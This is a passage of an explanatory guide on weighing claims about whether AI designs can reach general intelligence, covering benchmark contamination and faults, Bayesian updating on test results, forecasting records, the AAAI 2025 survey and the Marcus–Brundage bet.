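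This is a fair answer to anyone who concludes that a machine has no general intelligence because it fails on altered problems, such as the school mathematics in the Apple team's tests. It is a weaker answer to Chollet, whose definition is about how quickly people learn new skills. Most of Kilov's examples show that a skill doesn't transfer by itself, but the radiologist can still learn bridge. The effect of the hint also suggests that many participants could use the analogy but didn't think of it.

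### How scores mislead

A system can score well without the ability that a test is meant to reveal, most simply because its training data contained the answers. If a model has memorised a fraction c of the questions and would get a fraction a of the rest right, its score will be

$$c+(1-c)\,a$$

A model that would score 60 per cent on unfamiliar questions scores 70 per cent if it has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test. Outsiders can seldom measure what share of the questions a model has memorised, because companies don't publish their training data.

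Tests can also contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming, consists of 500 problems from real software projects. Hidden checks decide whether a model's repair works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed, and found faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Many of the checks rejected correct repairs, for instance because they required details that the problem hadn't mentioned. The audit also found that some of the problems had been in the training data of leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which could reproduce the original programmers' repairs. OpenAI stopped using the test to measure progress.

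The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 per cent of the whole test. If a solver that had not memorised the answers would fail all of them, its highest possible score is about 84 per cent. The best models at the time scored about 80 per cent, so faulty problems could account for most of their apparent failures. A score far above 84 per cent would be a reason to suspect memorisation.

Developers can also tune a system to a test without seeing any of its questions. ARC Prize shows its puzzles to people as coloured grids but gives them to models as grids of digits. In 2025 the foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 referred to the right colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which colour each digit stood for. Its training data had evidently included material about ARC. The model could still have worked out the rules of the hidden puzzles, but it was already familiar with the format.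 The Decoder credits relentless optimisation of this general sort for the success of AI systems on ARC-AGI-1.

Tuning is easiest when the questions are public. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that scored 100 per cent on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, at a cost of 2,986 dollars. Its developers could study those games beforehand, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on games it had never seen. Hidden questions are a better test, though developers can still use repeated scores to learn which changes help.

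Even a hard, carefully guarded test may not stay useful for long. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, with problems meant to challenge professional mathematicians. The best model at the time solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, after Epoch had revised the problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer be used to tell which of two leading models is better.

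## How to weigh a critic's claim about a design

A test such as ARC only works on a machine that exists, but funders and safety reviewers often have to judge a design before it is built, while a critic says it can't work and its builder says it will. They usually can't prove either claim, but they can find out exactly what each person is claiming and decide beforehand how much a given result should change their minds.

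### Questions for both sides

The four-step argument suggests what to ask:

| Ask the critic | Ask the builder |
|---|---|
| Which feature of natural intelligence does the design lack? | Which abilities should the design have, and which part produces each one? |
| Why does general intelligence require this feature, when people might simply happen to have it? | Why would these parts be enough? |
| Could the design acquire the feature by learning, or by using another program? | How will the design get whatever it lacks now? |
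| What will the design fail to do? | What will it do that existing systems can't? |
| By what date, and with how much computing power, will it still be failing? | By when will it succeed, and at what cost? |
| What result would change your mind? | What result would make you give up the design? |

Landgrebe and Smith, for example, explained what machines lack and why it matters, but they named no score or date. Builders also leave out important details. After OpenAI released its mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, asked whether the model had written each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or had worked in repeated rounds. Without the answer, outsiders can't tell how much of the ability belongs to the model and how much depends on having a checker.

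Armstrong and colleagues developed a scheme for judging predictions about AI that helps when the answers are vague. They divide predictions into four types:

- timelines and outcomes, such as "a machine will pass this test by 2030";
- scenarios, which say what will follow if something happens;
- plans, which say that a certain method will achieve a goal;
- issues and metastatements, which describe an obstacle to some approach or a fact about the whole field.

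In Armstrong and colleagues' scheme, a builder's proposal is a plan, and the critic's objection to it is an issue. They then classify the prediction by whether the person reached it through a model of causes, a trend, comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument, or the judgement of an expert or non-expert. They trust models more than judgement because other people can examine a model's assumptions.

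If a critic offers no testable prediction, you can try to extract one. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that minds can't be machines. He said that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a true sentence it can't prove, but that people can see the sentence is true. His argument implies no limit on what a machine will be able to do. Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker, testable claim from it, that advanced AI will have trouble with self-reference. They also find an unstated assumption that a real program behaves like an ideal reasoner, which proves everything its rules allow. A real program has limited time and makes mistakes, as people do.

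The extracted claim has to be fair. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a 2026 assessment of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts, considered a claim that could mean either that the very best models would stay proprietary or something broader. The narrow version was still true, but the scorecard graded the broad one because Aschenbrenner's policy advice depended on it. Likewise, a critic who concludes that a design is hopeless needs a claim strong enough to support that conclusion, and can't later defend the conclusion with a weaker one.

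### A bet on research mathematics

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave unusually clear answers to most of these questions. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 no AI would be able to write, on its own and at a cost comparable to that of human experts, papers as good as the best of 2025. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* gives the standard as number theory papers worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, with Litt as the judge. He staked 750 dollars against Besiroglu's 250. If p is the probability that AI fails, such a bet is worth taking only if

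$$250\,p\;\ge\;750\,(1-p)$$

which means that p must be at least 75 per cent.

Litt inferred that the models lacked something by comparing them with people. The models already knew more mathematics than any person, and a person who knew that much would almost certainly be doing excellent research, but the models weren't. In July 2025, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), he listed likely obstacles, including long-term planning, consistency and a shortage of training data. To explain why they mattered, he pointed out that contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He allowed that developers might soon overcome some or all of them.

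Suppose that you had read this in July 2025 and put the probability that a lack of long-term planning blocks LLMs from research mathematics at 70 per cent. You choose a test: will a model, without human help, solve an open problem that specialists have worked on for years? If the critic is right, you expect failure with probability 0.95. If the critic is wrong, the model may still fail for some other reason, so you give failure a probability of 0.30. Out of 1,000 imaginary cases, you would expect:

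| | Model fails | Model succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feature blocks the design | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Missing feature does not block it | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 755 | 245 | 1,000 |

If the model succeeds, you are in one of the 245 cases in the middle column, and the feature blocks the design in only 35 of them:

$$P(\text{blocked}\mid\text{success})=\frac{0.70\times0.05}{0.70\times0.05+0.30\times0.70}\approx0.14$$

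If it fails, the calculation uses the 755 cases in the first column:

$$P(\text{blocked}\mid\text{failure})=\frac{0.70\times0.95}{0.70\times0.95+0.30\times0.30}\approx0.88$$

So success lowers the probability that the critic is right from 70 per cent to about 14, and failure raises it to about 88. Success changes your view more because you expected it less. If failure is equally likely whether the critic is right or wrong, say with a probability of 0.60 in both cases, the test leaves your estimate at 70 per cent.

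The result depends on how good the test is. Suppose the answers might have been in the training data, so that a blocked model would succeed 40 per cent of the time and an unblocked one 80 per cent. Success would then lower the 70 per cent only to 54 per cent. Open problems make good tests because nobody has published the answers, though a model can still benefit from a proof of a similar result.

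Daniel Litt had bet against the AI models, and they succeeded. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him as saying in February 2026 that he expected to lose. On 1 August OpenAI announced new results on ten mathematical problems, and he conceded within days. The *Annals* had not yet accepted an AI-written paper, but he thought it would do so very soon.

Litt told Be Giant that he had been wrong in two ways. The models had acquired some of the missing abilities more easily than he expected, and others turned out to be unnecessary, because the models could make up for them with abilities no person has. You can't tell from a test result alone which of these happened. He still thinks the models lack many of the skills mathematicians use. He had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which was not true in August. The 14 per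 cent therefore applies only to the kinds of problem that models have solved, and a claim about the rest of mathematics has to be tested separately.

### Designs that exist only on paper

A proposal has no behaviour to test, but its builder can still provide evidence before asking anyone to pay for the whole thing.

The easiest evidence to get is a part that works by itself. If a design needs a component that learns new concepts from a few examples, the builder can test that component on unfamiliar examples now. It should do better than an ordinary method with the same data and computing power, because otherwise there is no reason, apart from its name, to think it special.

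A builder can test whether a part matters by removing it and measuring the difference, which researchers call an ablation. AlphaGo judged positions partly with a neural network and partly by simulating quick games to the end. Its developers tried each method alone, and the version with both won at least 95 per cent of its games against the others, which is good evidence that both methods were useful. If removing a part called "the planner" hardly changes the results, whatever planning the system does must come from somewhere else.

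A builder may reply that the parts are useful only in combination, as in Goertzel's designs. Two parts are enough to test this. Suppose a system scores 10 points with neither part, 20 with only the first and 25 with only the second. If their contributions added up, it would score 35 with both. A score of 60 would show that they help each other, and a score of 36 would suggest that the rest of the design won't produce much synergy either.

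Improvement with scale is harder to fake. The builder makes the system at three or four sizes and forecasts how well the next size will do. If errors fall from 40 per cent to 20 and then 10 with each tenfold increase in computing power, the builder can forecast 5 per cent for the next size. If they fall from 40 to 36 to 35, more computing power probably won't help much unless something else changes. The builder has to measure errors on a task that matters, not just on predicting text.

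Predictions registered in advance are useful for every kind of design, but they take some skill to write. *Hurtling through 2026*, which scored January forecasts in August, gives examples with a low and a high threshold. One low threshold was that an AI, given a single paragraph of instructions, would make a decent choose-your-own-adventure game with at least two hours of play. Two AI models rated this as probably met already, because people were selling games advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The forecaster suspected that most of those games had needed more human work than one paragraph, and also admitted setting the two thresholds for AI films too close together. Such problems are much easier to admit when the original wording is public.

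### Who has to prove what

A researcher who wants money for a design should have to show that it is promising, because the money has other uses. Suppose that the design failed the test above, so there is an 88 per cent chance that it is blocked. Building it would cost 100 million dollars, and it would be worth 500 million if it worked. Its expected value is then at most 12 per cent of 500 million, or 60 million, so a funder can reasonably refuse even if the critic hasn't proved that the design is impossible. But the funder might still pay 2 million for a working part or an ablation, since a good result could change the decision.

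When the question is safety, the same 12 per cent leads to the opposite decision. Suppose that one in ten working systems of this kind would cause 10 billion dollars of damage that a safety review could prevent. The expected saving is

$$0.12\times0.10\times10\ \text{billion}=120\ \text{million dollars}$$

so a review that costs 10 million is well worth having. Anyone who wants to skip it because "this design will never be intelligent" has to get the 12 per cent below 1 per cent, which takes much better evidence than a funder needs to say no. A system can also be dangerous without general intelligence, so even proof that the critic is right would not settle the matter.

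Builders should use the same probability of reaching AGI when they raise money and when they plan for risk. A company that tells investors its design will probably reach AGI can't reasonably tell a regulator that the possibility is too remote to plan for. Likewise, a critic who thinks AGI is decades away has to decide how sure they are of that before opposing precautions.

### Expertise and track records

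Psychologists who study expert judgement have found that its quality depends mostly on the task. Experts do well on repeated, predictable problems that they can divide into parts, especially if they soon learn whether they were right. They do badly on unique problems with little feedback. Armstrong and colleagues apply this work to AI and place predicting when AGI will arrive in the second group.

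It makes sense to judge expertise separately for each step of the argument. A psychologist has good evidence about which features human minds have, and an engineer who regularly trains models gets quick feedback about what a design can learn. Neither has had feedback on the premise that general intelligence requires those human features, because until recently nobody had built a nonhuman system that could count as generally intelligent.

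Trusting even excellent credentials has misled people. In 1955 four organisers, including Minsky and Shannon, proposed that ten researchers spend a summer at Dartmouth College working on machines that could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. They knew as much about computers as anyone at a time when an advanced machine, the IBM 701, had about 9 kilobytes of memory. Armstrong and colleagues say that the Dartmouth forecast would have seemed the most reliable one available but turned out to be very wrong, and that Dreyfus, an outsider, did much better over the following years.

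Predictions of when AI will arrive have a poor record. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute collected 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for its arrival. Excluding those after 2100, the dates given by experts had a standard deviation of 26 years and those given by non-experts 27, so the experts agreed with one another hardly more than the non-experts did. More than a third of all the predictions put AI's arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

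Armstrong and colleagues explain part of the difficulty by distinguishing grind from insight. Steady work with known methods makes fairly predictable progress, but nobody knows when a new idea will come. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might need insight. In July 2025, Litt thought it obvious that an AI proof of the hypothesis was not clearly on the horizon. Sixteen months later, Claude and Alpöge finished one.

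To compare forecasters fairly, you need a score that takes account of how confident they were. A common one, the Brier score, is

$$(p-o)^2$$

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gave 95 per cent to an event that didn't happen scores 0.90, someone who gave 60 per cent scores 0.36, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. You need many forecasts, averaged, before the score means much.

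In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor checked a collection of forecasts about that year and found that most had expected too much of AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, which Taylor judged false in any meaningful sense. Taylor, however, had underestimated how well reasoning models would do on a word puzzle. People who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make bold short-term predictions, so the collection was not a random sample and can't show that builders are worse forecasters than critics.

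When an author's reputation might be influencing you, Armstrong and colleagues also suggest imagining that the Archbishop of Canterbury had written the same argument. If you then find it much less convincing, you were relying on the author's reputation.

### What the 2025 survey can support

Critics often cite the survey in the AAAI report of March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and more than 60 per cent thought human-like reasoning would need symbolic methods. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports 475 respondents, of whom 67 per cent worked in universities and 19 per cent in companies. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) explains that the report covers 17 topics, of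 which AGI is only one.

Respondents to the AAAI (2025) survey chose which topics to answer questions about. AAAI (2025) warns about this in its chapter on embodied AI, a topic that only 31 per cent chose. Three-quarters of that group thought embodiment was important for the future of AI research, but the chapter says that a body is "not strictly necessary" for learning models of cause and effect. A feature can be important to research without being necessary for intelligence, so majorities like this one don't support the premise that intelligence requires the feature.

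You can treat the 76 per cent who doubt the approach as evidence, much as you would a test result. Suppose the probability of such a majority is 0.80 if the approach can't reach AGI, and 0.50 if it can, because experts often fail to foresee what a method will do. If you began with a 50 per cent probability that the approach can't reach AGI, the survey would raise it to 62 per cent. That is a much smaller change than the 76 per cent figure might lead you to expect.

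The survey's wording has also become harder to apply. An LLM that has learned to reason by trial and error and uses Lean to check its work might be a scaled-up version of the approaches of early 2025, or it might be a new approach. Respondents who said "unlikely" could disagree about which it is. Nothing has clearly proved them wrong, since people still dispute whether AGI has arrived. But they answered before the mathematical results of 2026, which changed Litt's mind, so the figure is a poor guide to what they think now.

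The doubt has more support when the work is messy. 80,000 Hours' August 2026 review, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, lists the gap between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. In the best attempts to measure this gap, researchers have put models in charge of simulated vending machines, had a group of them organise live events, and let AI managers run a real café and a shop, including the staff, suppliers and government paperwork. A new survey could ask when AI will do such jobs as well as a competent person, and the answers would be easier to check than forecasts of AGI.

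### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The best-known public test of a critic's forecast is the bet between Marcus and Brundage. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks, excluding anything that needs a body:

1. follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it without inventing anything;
2. answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text;
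3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious false statements;
4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs, from an ordinary description;
7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer prize;
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
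9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize;
10. turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human help. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. The systems may be partly tailored to each task, but ten completely separate systems won't count. A panel of judges will decide, and may take months to do so. The loser gives money to a charity the winner chooses, 20,000 dollars if Brundage loses and 2,000 dollars if Marcus does. Taken at face value, these odds make sense for Brundage only if he thinks he has at least a 20/22, or 91 per cent, chance of winning. Both men point out that one can't infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

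In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning. Marcus then predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor judged this correct, but added that AI could perhaps already do the reading task. On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks.

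That count looks too low after the autumn. Models have since produced enormous amounts of computer-checked mathematics, which makes the task about proofs seem within reach. The clarified rules suggest testing an AI on 20 papers from different areas and requiring it to succeed on all 20. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also suggest that AI may soon manage the video games, though ARC's games are much smaller than commercial ones. The Riemann hypothesis is a discovery of the highest rank, but Alpöge's guidance was probably more than "little or no human involvement". The bet has nearly 13 months left.

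A win for Brundage would be much stronger evidence than a win for Marcus. Only seven of the tasks don't require a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel prize, so completing eight takes at least one achievement at that level, which almost nobody manages. Suppose the person from earlier, who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that LLMs lack something essential, expects Marcus to win with probability 0.99 if they do and 0.80 if they don't. A win for Marcus should then raise the 70 per cent only to 74, while a loss should lower it to about 10.

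### Theories that only retreat

Critics who lose such a bet and builders who miss a deadline may both have good explanations. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought that scientists are often right to protect a theory from an early failure by changing one of their other assumptions. He called a research programme progressive if its revisions led to new predictions that came true, and degenerating if each revision only explained away the latest failure.

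The same move has both succeeded and failed in astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. Mercury strayed too, so in 1859 he proposed another planet, Vulcan, near the Sun. Astronomers searched for decades and never found it, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a different theory of gravity.

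Dreyfus's later view of chess as a narrow domain was a retreat, because it led to no new prediction that could have turned out false. Marcus took more of a risk in 2024 by forecasting that mathematics would benefit most. If AI becomes equally good at work that no program can check, he should accept that his forecast failed. Explaining the result by a newly discovered peculiarity of that work would be a retreat.

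When their forecasts fail, builders push the dates back. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Taylor quotes him as saying in 2025 that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". On 31 August 2026 he said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. His predicted dates have stayed about one to two years away, and the latest forecast leaves out physical work. Marcus twice offered to bet him a million dollars and got no reply.

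The research programme should be judged separately from Musk's bad forecasts, though. Researchers successfully forecast the errors of larger language models, which counts as progress by Lakatos's test. But supporting a claim about general intelligence requires successful predictions about general abilities.

Lakatos thought it could be reasonable to stay with a degenerating programme, as long as its supporters admitted how poor its record was. He did not think people could use his test to decide when to give up. Neural networks attracted little support for years after Minsky and Papert's 1969 book, but the people who kept working on them turned out to be right.
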